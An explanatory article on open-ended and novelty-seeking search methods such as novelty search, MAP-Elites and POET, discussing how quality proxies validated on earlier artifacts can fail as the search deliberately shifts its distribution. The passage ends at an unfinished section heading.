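# Open-ended and novelty-seeking search, and what it does to proxies validated on earlier data

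## Search distributions, proxies and deliberate shift

Open-ended search is a family of computational methods that keep producing things unlike what they produced before, such as pictures, computer programs, ways for a simulated robot to walk, or practice worlds for a learning agent. Researchers call these products artifacts. Most optimization methods, by contrast, look for one best answer and stop when they no longer improve on it. Open-ended search grew out of attempts to imitate biological evolution in a computer. Machine-learning researchers have since taken it up, some because they believe very capable AI will need it.

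All these methods usually produce too many new artifacts to examine by hand, so people use a computed score to decide which ones are good. They checked that score, if at all, on artifacts that existed at the time, and the search then deliberately moves away from those artifacts. The score may still work on the new artifacts or it may be worthless, and the values look much the same in both cases.

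### A proxy and its warrant

A company wants to hire clerks who will do the job well for years. That is the target, which is what the designer of a selection procedure wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Nobody can measure it on the day of the interview, so the company relies on the score from a written exam. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target. Suppose the company once hired 400 applicants without looking at their scores, compared the scores with supervisors' ratings three years later, and found that higher scores went with higher ratings. The mix of people who applied in those years is the validation distribution, the distribution of cases on which someone checked the proxy against the target. The comparison gives the company a warrant, which is evidence that entitles it to rely on the exam for a given set of people.

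The exam was validated only for a given set of people. Suppose a cram school opens across the road and drills its students on old papers. The exam is the same and the old data are still accurate, but they describe applicants who had never attended a cram school. The exam may still predict performance well, but the company no longer has grounds to say so. Once the evidence for a proxy stops applying, it can take years to find out whether the proxy still works.

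### Goodhart's law and its extremal form

The best-known account of how proxies fail goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data will usually break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version in general circulation, which Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi repeat in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". ("Target" there means the number people aim at, which is the proxy in the vocabulary above.)

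*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes the slogan more exact. It defines a set of possible states s, a goal G(s), and a measure M(s). A regulator who cannot see G admits only the states for which M(s) is at least some cutoff c, and raising c increases the optimization pressure. A Goodhart effect occurs when the statistical relation between M and G collapses under this kind of optimization. The paper keeps four mechanisms that Garrabrant had distinguished earlier. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, while causal and adversarial effects require somebody to interfere, either by acting on the system in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal or by pursuing their own aims. The cram school example involves some of both kinds of interference.

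The regressional effect is the mild one. It occurs when M is G plus noise, as when an exam mark is skill plus luck. If skill and luck are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, an applicant with a mark of m has an expected skill of m/2. On average, the company therefore gets half the improvement in skill that it would expect from the marks alone. Applicants with higher marks still make better clerks on average, however high the marks go.

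In the extremal effect, selection for a high M pushes towards unusual states, where a relation that held among ordinary states may not hold. Suppose the true value of a candidate with some feature x is G(x) = x − x²/100, and that everyone in the validation data had an x between 0 and 10. The straight line M(x) = x fits those people with an error of at most 1, so the company adopts it as a proxy. At x = 50, the proxy is 50 and the true value is 25, its maximum. At x = 100, the proxy is 100 and the true value is 0. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, where terms too small to notice in the observed range become large outside it.

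They separate it from a change of regime, in which the measure is exactly right where people tested it but a different process operates elsewhere. Wind speed depends on height in one way below the atmospheric boundary layer and in another way above it, so someone who had learned the lower relation perfectly would still be wrong higher up. Someone trying to fix a proxy in advance might in principle have found the bend in the curve through more careful statistics on the old candidates, but could not have found the second wind regime from any amount of low-altitude data.

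### A fixed pool and a moving distribution

The cutoff picture simplifies by assuming that the states exist from the start and the regulator only chooses among them. Manheim and Garrabrant note in a footnote that selection can take other forms, such as evolution, where the likely next states descend from those favoured in the previous round. They did not need that case to explain the basic effects, but it is the main case for open-ended search.

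If a feature is normally distributed among candidates, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest value among 1,000 candidates will be about 3.2, and the highest among a million will be about 4.9. Selecting more strictly from a fixed pool therefore reaches extreme values slowly, and it always picks a candidate from the pool who could also have been in the validation sample.

Now breed instead. Make 100 candidates and keep the upper half, whose average is about 0.8. Make the next 100 by scattering them around that average, as widely as before, and repeat. After ten rounds the method has looked at 1,000 candidates, the same number as before, and its next batch centres on about 8. A fixed pool would need more than a quadrillion members before anyone could expect to find a single one that far out. (The assumption that the spread renews itself does much of the work here. Real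 populations often run short of variation.)

The shift is in the search distribution, the probability distribution from which a method draws its next candidates at a given moment. A company's hiring choice this year does not determine who applies next year, but breeding changes the search distribution at every step, as does any learning program whose next attempts depend on which earlier attempts scored well.

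### Shift as a side effect and shift as the purpose

A search distribution can move without the search being open-ended. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) uses the term "directed search" for the usual practice in machine learning, in which a researcher writes down an objective function and an algorithm adjusts parameters to meet it. Directed search can move far from its starting point, but only as a side effect of improving the score. An engineer optimizing a bridge does not care whether the result resembles older bridges, and would be content if the best design were close to one she already knows. The distance tends to stop growing when the score stops improving. An engineer who distrusts the score for unfamiliar designs can also stop the search early or penalize such designs, though she gives up some score by doing so.

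Open-ended search rewards artifacts for differing from earlier ones. The remedy of keeping the search near the artifacts on which a proxy was validated is therefore unavailable, or requires giving up much of the novelty the search is meant to produce.

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, which is what the experimenter hopes to get, from the explicit incentives, which are the pressure that drives the search. In directed search the incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the objective, whereas in open-ended search it is more like a guess about what kind of pressure will yield something worth having among many products. Their example is biological evolution, where the pressure was to survive and reproduce and one of the products was human intelligence.

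A proxy for quality can drive the search, which exposes it to Goodhart's law, or it can only sort the output afterwards while a reward for novelty drives the search. In the second case, nothing pushes the proxy to an extreme, but an artifact can get an ordinary score while being unlike anything on which the score was checked. The extremal form of Goodhart's law therefore covers only part of the problem. The rest comes from the change in cases alone, which statisticians call distribution shift.

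Programs that reward novelty commonly measure it by keeping an archive of past candidates and summarizing each one with a behaviour descriptor, a short list of measured features. For a simulated robot in a maze, the descriptor might be the spot where it ends up. A new robot counts as novel if its end point is far from those in the archive. Two robots that finish on the same spot count as the same even if they took different routes, so what counts as novel depends on the chosen descriptor.

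### From artificial life to machine learning

Open-ended search began in artificial life, the study of "life as it could be" (Stepney, 2025, *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*). The phrase "open-ended evolution" had appeared in Lindgren's work by 1991, according to Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*. In Ray's Tierra, an early and much-imitated system, small programs copy themselves inside a shared computer memory. Ray designed the first replicator by hand, and evolution then produced parasites, followed by hyperparasites that exploited them. The programs had no set goal beyond persisting. Tierra and its relative Avida were rich at first but eventually petered out, and *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* contrasts them with the biosphere, which has apparently kept producing new forms for some four billion years. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019),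 in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, still judged the biosphere's degree of open-endedness to be out of reach of artificial life models.

Open-ended search moved into machine learning gradually. Soros and colleagues point to a 2008 paper by Lehman and a co-author that linked very ambitious machine-learning problems to the dynamics of open-ended evolution. Later, as Ecoffet and colleagues describe, researchers began to automate parts of their own work, such as designing neural networks and learning algorithms, where it is hard to predict which ideas will succeed. Foundation models, such as large language models, are the most recent addition. They are large models trained on internet-scale data and then reused for many tasks. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give two reasons for using them. They can produce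 sensible variations on an existing artifact, and they have learned from human data something about what people find interesting, so they can help decide what to explore next. In the second use, a proxy learned from past human work helps steer the search away from past work.

Hughes and colleagues also offer a formal definition of open-endedness, in terms of novelty and learnability for an observer. However, *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) says there is still no rigorous definition, and *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) calls creating credibly open-ended artificial systems an open problem.

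### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Writers on open-ended search often call it unbounded, but they do not all mean the same thing. They may mean that there is no limit on how far the search travels, that there is no end to new kinds of artifact, or that there is no fixed date after which the search distribution settles. The definitions that Soros and colleagues collect divide roughly along these lines. A 2008 definition requires the possibility of an "indefinite increase in complexity", Bedau's 1998 definition requires "significantly new kinds" of adaptive response, and Taylor's 1999 definition requires a system that does not stop at some stable position.

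A system can keep changing, move ever further from where it started, or keep producing new kinds of things, and it can do some of these without the others. A program that counts upward moves arbitrarily far from its starting point but never produces a new kind of thing. Hemlines that rise and fall forever keep changing but stay within the same range. We have to examine each real system to find out which of the three, if any, it does.

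Distance is the easiest kind of shift to picture. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, gives the example of a simulated creature with limbs of a new length. The terms that described earlier creatures also describe this one, with a different value for limb length, and Taylor calls such novelty exploratory. It occurs in a space of fixed and finite size, so strictly speaking it must run out. Taylor still counts its ongoing production as open-endedness, because the space may hold more combinations than evolution could visit in the lifetime of the universe. He borrows a distinction from Banzhaf and colleagues between systems that are open-ended in theory and systems that are effectively open-ended, and he is interested in the second kind. Distance requires a proxy to extrapolate, because it is applied to familiar quantities at unfamiliar values. If the distance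 had a known limit, a designer could at least try to build a few artifacts near that limit and check the proxy there.

New kinds of entity are harder to deal with. Taylor gives the examples of legs in a world where creatures had only slithered, which extend the existing idea of moving over land, and flight, which introduces a new idea. Packard and colleagues, drawing on work by Rasmussen and Sibani, make a similar distinction between exploration in machine learning, which searches a space of fixed size, and evolutionary expansion, which enlarges the space. They also describe a model by Hintze that keeps generating different entities that are statistically much alike, so endless difference is not enough to produce new kinds. New kinds are also hard to count, because an observer can gather statistics only on kinds of entity specified in advance.

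A score has the same problem. The clerks' exam gives no marks for proposing a filing system that would halve the number of clerks needed. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call this the verifier gap: the value of a new concept may depend on later tasks that nobody can yet express, so an evaluator built for present tasks cannot measure most of it. They distinguish this from a delay in getting results. A drug trial may take years, but people already know what would count as success.

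The third sense concerns time. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017) start from the fact that a finite, isolated, deterministic system must eventually repeat itself. A row of w cells, each either on or off and updated by a fixed rule, has only 2^w possible states, so it repeats within 2^w steps. That limit is 1,024 steps for ten cells, but by 300 cells it has 91 digits and is too large to matter in practice. They therefore call a system unbounded if it goes longer without repeating than an equivalent isolated system could, which is possible only when something outside keeps disturbing it.

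Hughes and colleagues handle time differently, by giving the observer a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge, automatically ordered set of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it finitely open-ended with a horizon of about one month. They attribute the levelling to the limits of the task space and of the agent's neural network. They could identify the horizon only after the levelling had begun. Anyone who plans to check a proxy just once, on the distribution where the search settles, needs to know in advance when that will happen, and a search that is unbounded in this third sense never settles.

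## Novelty search and quality-diversity archives

Novelty search is the simplest method that deliberately shifts its search distribution. It selects candidates for being unlike earlier ones, regardless of quality. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced it as a way to solve problems that defeat ordinary optimization, and *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested it at greater length. Quality-diversity (QD) algorithms reintroduce a quality score and apply it to many candidates that an ordinary optimizer would have discarded.

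### Deception

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, gives each one a fitness score, lets the best scorers reproduce with random changes, and repeats. If fitness measures closeness to a goal, this works well as long as every useful step brings a candidate closer. Lehman and Stanley give the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when the wearer pulls, as a case where this condition fails. To escape, the wearer has to push both fingers further in. An algorithm that kept only the attempts with the fingers furthest apart would discard this necessary step.

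They call an objective function deceptive when it leads the search in the wrong direction like this, and the intermediate candidates that lead to a solution stepping stones. They argue that the more ambitious the goal is, the harder it is to know in advance what the stepping stones look like, and so to write a score that rewards them.

A score can be deceptive even when it identifies success correctly, which makes deception different from the faults that fall under Goodhart's law. For example, if robots in a maze are scored by their straight-line distance from the exit, a robot with a perfect score has reached the exit. But the score is a poor way to choose parents, because a robot stuck in a dead end beside the exit outscores one that is halfway along the only open route.

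### How novelty search works

The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor. For the maze robot, Lehman and Stanley used the spot where it ends up, which takes two numbers. Each candidate is a small neural network that steers the robot. It runs through the maze once, and the program records where the robot stopped. The program then computes the candidate's novelty, ρ, as its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

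ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the candidate, and μᵢ is the i-th closest behaviour to it in the current population and the archive combined. The designer sets k by trial, and the 2008 experiments used 15. The candidates with the highest ρ reproduce, with mutations, and the others drop out.

Any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold also enters the archive and becomes a possible neighbour for all later candidates. In the 2008 paper, the threshold fell by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and rose by 20% if more than four candidates entered over the same span. Every candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its novelty.

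Suppose the descriptor is a single number, k is 2, the archive holds behaviours at 0, 1 and 2, and we ignore the rest of the population. A candidate at 5.5 has its nearest neighbours at 2 and 1, at distances of 3.5 and 4.5, so it scores 4.0. A candidate at 1.5 scores 0.5. Selection favours the first, and some of its offspring will land near it. Once the archive contains a behaviour at 5, a candidate at 5.5 has neighbours at distances of 0.5 and 3.5, and scores 2.0. After another entry at 6, it scores 0.5, which is no better than the candidate at 1.5 did. (The 2011 paper squares the distances, which changes the figures but not the decline.)

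An ordinary fitness score depends only on the candidate, so it doesn't change during the search. In novelty search, a behavior's score falls as the search visits it, so the population has to keep moving to new behaviors to keep its scores up. The program checks whether each candidate has solved the problem only to decide when to stop, and the result doesn't affect which candidates breed.

Lehman and Stanley describe novelty as "a proxy for stepping stones", and they expected searching for it to do better than aimless wandering for two reasons. First, a robot's body and surroundings limit the possible outcomes, so an endless variety of networks leads to a manageable number of end points. Second, their evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, starts with very small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first. For example, once the search has found every easy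 way for a two-legged robot to fall over, a robot can do something new only by staying up a little longer.

### The maze experiment

The 2011 paper uses two simulated mazes, in which a robot must get from start to goal in a fixed time. The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that show roughly which way the goal lies. It has no map, so evolution has to find a network that can steer it through the maze. Both mazes have blind alleys that lead towards the goal. In the hard one, the search has to pass through areas of much lower fitness to reach the goal.

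Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with identical settings under three reward schemes, 40 times per scheme on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. The first scheme rewarded ending close to the goal, the second rewarded novelty, and the third, a control, assigned random scores. A robot succeeded if it finished within five units of the goal.

Fitness-based search and novelty search both solved the medium maze in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and fitness-based search needed 56,334. Search with random scores solved it in 21 runs. On the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, fitness-based search in 3 and search with random scores in 4. (A later passage in the paper gives 4 instead of 3 for fitness-based search.) Selecting on an accurate measure of distance from the goal therefore worked no better on this maze than selecting on random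 scores.

Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, so the counts show that this can happen, but not how often. In their second experiment, which was not designed to be deceptive, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for a search that rewarded distance. The best walkers covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply "better". For example, once novelty search finds a solution, it rewards improvements to it only if they happen to look new.

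### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity (QD) algorithms try to find candidates that perform well while keeping the variety that novelty search produces. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in full the most widely used one, MAP-Elites. The user supplies a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. The algorithm divides each feature's range into intervals to form a grid of cells, and looks for the fastest robot in each cell.

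MAP-Elites begins by generating some random designs and putting each one in the cell that matches its features. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the design there (sometimes mixing in parts of another design), tests the copy, and works out which cell the copy belongs in. It stores the copy in that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the design already there. The stored designs are the "elites" in the algorithm's name.

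Suppose height is the only feature and there are three cells. The best short robot runs at 3 metres per second, the best medium one runs at 5, and the tall cell is empty. If a mutated copy of the medium robot turns out tall and runs at only 0.4, MAP-Elites keeps it because the tall cell was empty. If a copy of the short robot is also short and runs at 2.5, MAP-Elites discards it because the short cell already holds a faster robot, even though the copy is six times as fast as the tall one. Later, a copy of the tall robot might come out at medium height, run at 6, and take the medium cell. Mouret and Clune call robots like the tall one stepping stones, which an ordinary optimizer would have discarded immediately. They think such detours are one reason why MAP-Elites often finds a better overall winner than algorithms that look only for a winner.

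Some cells may never be filled, either because a robot of that height and weight is physically impossible or because the search failed to find one. The finished map looks the same in both cases.

### One proxy in every cell

MAP-Elites uses whatever performance measure the user supplies, without checking its accuracy. If the user computes a robot's speed in a simulator, the algorithm uses that as a proxy for the real robot's speed in every cell of the map. Suppose engineers had compared the simulator with real robots between half a metre and one metre tall, but the map covered heights up to three metres. The map would show a speed in each cell at every height, without marking which heights were outside the range the engineers had tested.

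There is a further problem in the tall cells. The previous section distinguished a proxy that drives the search from one that only sorts the products of a search for novelty. MAP-Elites does some of both. The grid keeps designs in unfamiliar regions because they are unfamiliar, and within each cell the highest score wins. The three-metre robot on the map is therefore the one, out of all the tall robots tested, that the simulator liked best. If the simulator makes larger errors for tall robots, the competition in the tall cells will favour designs that profit from those errors. An ordinary optimizer with the same simulator returns one suspect design, whereas MAP-Elites can return one per cell. (Researchers have used it to evolve images that satisfy an image classifier, a case taken up in a later section.)

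An archive also gives some protection against a bad proxy, because the user can choose from many designs. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, expect users to pick from the collection using knowledge that the score leaves out, such as which designs look good or are easy to manufacture. Janmohamed and Cully (2025), in *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces*, make a similar point about new materials, where a varied collection leaves alternatives if some prove impractical to synthesize. Having this choice helps when the proxy fails in only some cells. If the simulator gets friction wrong for every robot, all the elites may have been selected because of the same error.

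### Elites that got lucky

Performance measurements are often noisy. A walking robot may start from a slightly different posture each time, or a game-playing program may meet an easy opponent. By default, MAP-Elites tests each candidate once and never retests the ones it stores, so a candidate that scored well by luck can occupy its cell for a long time.

Suppose every candidate that lands in a cell has a true quality of 10, and each test adds normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 candidates, the cell's occupant is the one that scored highest. Its expected score is about 13.2, although it is no better than the other 999. A new candidate with a true quality of 12 has about a one in nine chance of scoring above 13.2 and replacing it, so the algorithm will probably reject the better candidate.

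The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between cells. A cell that has received only 10 candidates of true quality 10 will show a score of about 11.5, and a cell that has received more candidates of the same quality will tend to show a higher one. Somebody reading the map would conclude that the designs in the second cell are better, when the search has only visited that cell more often. The noisy trial that produces a candidate's score usually determines its descriptor too, so a candidate may occupy a cell that it would not land in on a second trial.

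This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it occurs in every cell. Testing each candidate repeatedly reduces it. If the user spends the same 1,000 trials on 100 candidates tested ten times each, the occupant's average score will overstate its quality by about 0.8 instead of 3.2, but the search will cover only a tenth as many candidates. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues mention keeping several individuals in each cell as another remedy. Flageat and Cully's 2024 paper presents evaluation methods and new algorithms for this setting, which they call uncertain quality-diversity. In one of their robot tasks, Janmohamed and Cully treat the reproducibility of a result as a second objective alongside energy use. These methods address only random error. If the simulator is wrong about tall robots in the same way every time, averaging ten runs won't remove the error.

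### When the space fills up

Whether novelty search can keep shifting forever depends first on whether its descriptor space is bounded. In the earlier example of behaviours on a line, k is 2. If the line runs only from 0 to 10, a candidate scores 0.5 wherever it lands once the archive has an entry at every whole number, and 0.05 once it has an entry at every tenth of a unit. Novelty scores shrink as the archive grows, and because they are the same everywhere, they no longer favour one direction over another.

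Larger cases seem to behave the same way. The theoretical paper *Novelty search* asserts that, in the long run, the method behaves like a uniform random search. In *BR-NS*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) ran novelty search in a deceptive maze with the robot's final position as the descriptor, and the archive converged to cover the maze evenly.

The search can still produce new entries, but they may barely differ from earlier ones. If the novelty threshold falls whenever admissions stop, as it did in the 2008 experiments, the archive accepts smaller and smaller differences. Lehman and Stanley note that a maze search could continue indefinitely after the robot reaches the goal, producing networks that stop the robot in slightly different places, a result they call "underwhelming" to a human observer.

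The population also keeps changing after the search has reached the edges of its space, as Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*. The population never covers the space perfectly evenly, so some region is always a little sparser than the rest, and candidates there score higher until it fills. Selection therefore keeps favouring individuals whose offspring move easily around the space. The researchers generated 5,000 mutated offspring from each individual in a maze population, divided the maze into 2,500 squares, and recorded how many squares the offspring reached and how evenly they were spread. Both measures rose and stayed high over runs of 1,000 generations. In the terms of the previous section, this search does not settle, but the range of outcomes it can reach has stopped growing.

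A proxy is easier to check when the descriptor space is bounded, because once the archive covers that space evenly, an evaluator can draw a test sample from every region the search can reach. But the sample is even only in the features the descriptor records. A network from generation 50 and one from generation 900 may stop the robot at the same spot and have nothing else in common, so a proxy that worked for the first may fail for the second.

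The archive must also be large enough to keep a record of where the search has been. If it is too small, old entries drop out, the places they marked count as novel again, and the search can revisit them repeatedly. Salehi and colleagues propose testing for this by comparing the average novelty of a past generation's population at the time with the average that later generations would assign to it. The later average should be lower. If it is often higher, the search is losing its record of where it has been. They also describe a method that needs no archive, in which one neural network learns to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The first network's error is low for behaviours it has trained on and high for new ones, so the error can serve as the novelty score.

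The archive size that novelty search needs depends on the behavior descriptor. When Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to the latest 250 entries in the hard maze, the search still succeeded in all 40 runs, but their descriptor had only two numbers. Salehi and colleagues designed a task with a 32-number descriptor to show the problems with small archives.

### Getting lost in open ground

Novelty search can struggle when the space it explores has no edges. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that the robot could wander off into an empty plain, and novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. On the plain, a robot can reach a new place by setting off at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about mazes. Inside the walls, it could reach new places only by learning to get past obstacles, so the walls partly guided the search, as an objective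 would otherwise have done.

Rewarding closeness to the goal was no better, with 2 successes out of 100. The robot had only a fixed time to cross the plain, so the plain was finite in practice. Novelty search ran into trouble when easy but useless novelty became much more plentiful than useful novelty. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) write more generally that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains".

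Lehman and Stanley suggest minimal criteria as a remedy. The idea comes from biology, where organisms live in very different ways but every surviving lineage has managed to reproduce. A designer can require each candidate to pass some test before its novelty counts. In the maze with missing walls, she might require the robot to finish inside the original outline, which would remove the plain from the search without specifying where the robot should go.

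A minimal criterion restores a quality threshold to novelty search. It exerts less pressure than a score because candidates gain nothing by exceeding the threshold. But searching for novelty among the candidates that pass means looking for as many different ways of passing as possible, some of which the designer may not have anticipated. If she checked the criterion on the first few hundred candidates, the search will later apply it to many unfamiliar ones, even though nothing drives the search to exploit it.

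### Spaces with unknown limits

Some recent work presents methods for "unbounded" descriptor spaces. Janmohamed and Cully use the word narrowly, for spaces whose limits are unknown in advance. A grid like that of MAP-Elites needs limits from the start, because the user has to decide where the first and last cells go.

Their main example is a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that walks in any direction for 1,000 time steps, with its final position as the descriptor. In preliminary runs, they estimated that it could get about 60 units from the origin along each axis. They then tested a grid-based method with grids that extended to 60, 20, and 80 units. The method did worse with both wrong sizes. With the small grid it could not explore the whole space, and with the large one it reached the edges but found poorer solutions.

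The paper's own method, MOUR-QD, keeps each solution at its actual position in descriptor space instead of assigning it to a grid cell, and compares it with the others within a certain radius. Because there are several objectives, a new solution removes a neighbour only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Over ten runs of about a million evaluations each on the ant task, MOUR-QD did better than even the grid with the right limits.

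The ant still cannot get much further than 60 units. MOUR-QD finds an existing limit, which is useful to an engineer but is not the endless novelty of the biosphere. Because only the search reveals this limit, anyone who wanted to check a proxy over the whole range beforehand would have to run something like the search first.

Archives without a grid have a weakness at the frontier. On two standard tasks, MOUR-QD covered less of the descriptor space than the grid-based method, and Janmohamed and Cully suspect that it has difficulty keeping solutions near the edges. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe the mechanism, called erosion. A higher-scoring solution slightly nearer the middle replaces one far from the rest, then may be replaced in the same way, and the frontier moves inwards. A quality score can therefore slow the shift that the archive is meant to produce.

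### The descriptor as a choice

The discussion above takes the descriptor as given, but someone has to choose it. Woolley and Stanley call this the most challenging aspect of novelty search. Doncieux and colleagues use a maze robot to show how the choice can go wrong. Suppose the descriptor were the direction the robot faces at the end, instead of the place where it stops. A robot could then cover the whole behaviour space by spinning on the spot at the start, without exploring any of the maze.

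Final position works as a descriptor because the goal is a position, so a search that covers the whole maze will eventually reach it. Novelty search ignores the objective when it chooses parents, but the designer used her knowledge of the objective to choose the descriptor. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge this. They argue that their comparison with fitness-based search is fair because both methods use only the robot's final position, and they say that the descriptor must capture the differences in behaviour one hopes to distinguish.

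They also tested how much the choice of descriptor matters by running novelty search on the hard maze with others. One recorded the robot's position 200 times along its route, which gives 400 numbers and a vastly larger space, but performance hardly changed. Another divided the maze into squares and treated all end points in a square as identical. With 16 squares, the worst grid they tried, the search still usually found the goal but took about three times as many evaluations as before.

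With a third descriptor, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, down from 39. This descriptor recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, which the fitness scheme had also used. It treats all the points on a circle around the goal as one behaviour, so a robot in a dead end and a robot on the open route can look identical, and the second may never get into the archive. Lehman and Stanley conclude that the amount of detail matters less than whether the descriptor keeps the stepping stones distinct. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (2011) takes a similar approach. It uses the way a new descriptor changes the relationships between pairs of genotypes to try to predict whether the search will need less computation.

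The descriptor is therefore also a proxy, for the differences that matter to the designer, and like any proxy it can stop being valid. It may group together things that now differ in important ways. For example, if all earlier creatures slithered and the descriptor is final position, the first creature with legs counts as a duplicate when it walks to a spot that others have already reached. MAP-Elites would keep it only if it scored higher than the creature already in that cell. The descriptor may also separate things whose difference no longer matters, as it did on the empty plain. Someone who watches only the archive's coverage will notice neither failure, because coverage is measured with the same descriptor.

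One response is to let people judge which behaviours matter. Woolley and Stanley showed a user a set of behaviours, let the user pick the promising ones, and used short runs of novelty search to generate more from them. In the deceptive mazes, this was three to four times as fast as novelty search alone.

Another response is to learn the descriptor from data. Janmohamed and Cully build on AURORA, which trains a neural network to compress each candidate's recorded behaviour into a few numbers, which serve as the descriptor. Early candidates tend to be less varied than later ones, so AURORA retrains the network as the search goes on. After each retraining, it empties the archive and reinserts the solutions using their new descriptors. Two solutions that counted as different before retraining may now count as the same, and the archive may then keep only one of them.

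A learned descriptor can pick up differences that nobody thought to name, which helps when the search is meant to find new kinds of thing, but only if those differences are present in the data the designer records. In Janmohamed and Cully's one maze task, the network's input was an image of the robot's position at the last time step, with the maze removed, so it could not have distinguished two routes to the same spot. To judge the learned archives, they projected them onto a grid of hand-defined features, where MOUR-QD reached about 80% of the score of a method that had used those features from the start. They add that some of the gap may reflect diversity in aspects of movement that the grid does not record.

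## Generators of environments and tasks

Novelty search and MAP-Elites vary the robots in a fixed maze, while a generator of environments also varies the maze. It makes practice tasks for a learning agent and replaces them as the agent improves, so the distribution of tasks changes during training.

The designer wants tasks that will teach the agent something useful. Nobody can tell from the task alone whether it will, so each generator relies on a proxy, usually a number computed from the agent's attempts. The number for the same task changes as the agent learns. For example, a narrow ditch is good practice for a walking robot that has just learned to stand, but it stops being useful once the robot can jump.

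### How POET works

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that generates obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged robots to cross them. A small neural network controls each robot. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the attempt. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

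POET keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with its own walker. It begins with one flat course and one walker controlled by an untrained network. A few numbers set each course's stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps, and ground roughness.

At regular intervals, POET takes the courses whose walkers score at least 200 and makes up to 512 altered copies, for example by widening the gaps by 0.4 units. It tries a walker on each copy and discards the copy if the score is below 50, which suggests the course is too hard to learn from, or above 300, which suggests it is too easy. It then admits a limited number of the remaining copies, giving priority to those least like earlier courses. The paper's account of the experiments gives a different rule, which favours the copies with the lowest scores. When the population exceeds its limit, which was 20 in the main runs, POET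 removes the oldest courses.

POET trains each walker on its own course using evolution strategies. It tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and shifts the network's weights towards the versions that scored best.

POET also periodically tests whether a walker from one course does better on another course than the walker already there. If so, a copy of the better walker replaces the existing one. In one run, the walker on a flat course had learned to shuffle without fully standing up. POET moved a copy to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the shuffling walker after the same amount of training.

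### POET against direct training

Wang and colleagues used the same optimizer to train new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had generated and solved. The best scores from five attempts on each course were 17.9 on one with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps, far below the 230 needed to count as solved. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

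They also tried a more demanding comparison, training a walker on a series of courses that progressed step by step from flat ground to a target course. This training used as much computation as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to that target. They graded courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps of at least 2.4 units, gaps of at least 6, and a roughness of at least 4.5. The step-by-step training often worked for courses that met one condition, but failed on those that met two or three. With transfer switched off, POET solved no courses that met all three.

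These comparisons use only courses that POET had already solved, so they exclude any course that direct training could solve but POET never reached. The results therefore support the claim that POET can solve courses that direct training cannot, but they don't show that POET would be the better choice for a course chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching such a target.

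POET uses a score between 50 and 300 as its proxy for a useful task. Walkers trained on courses in that range went on to solve much harder ones, which is indirect evidence for the proxy. The limits are specific to this walker and its points system, so anyone applying POET to another domain would have to choose new ones.

### What Enhanced POET changed

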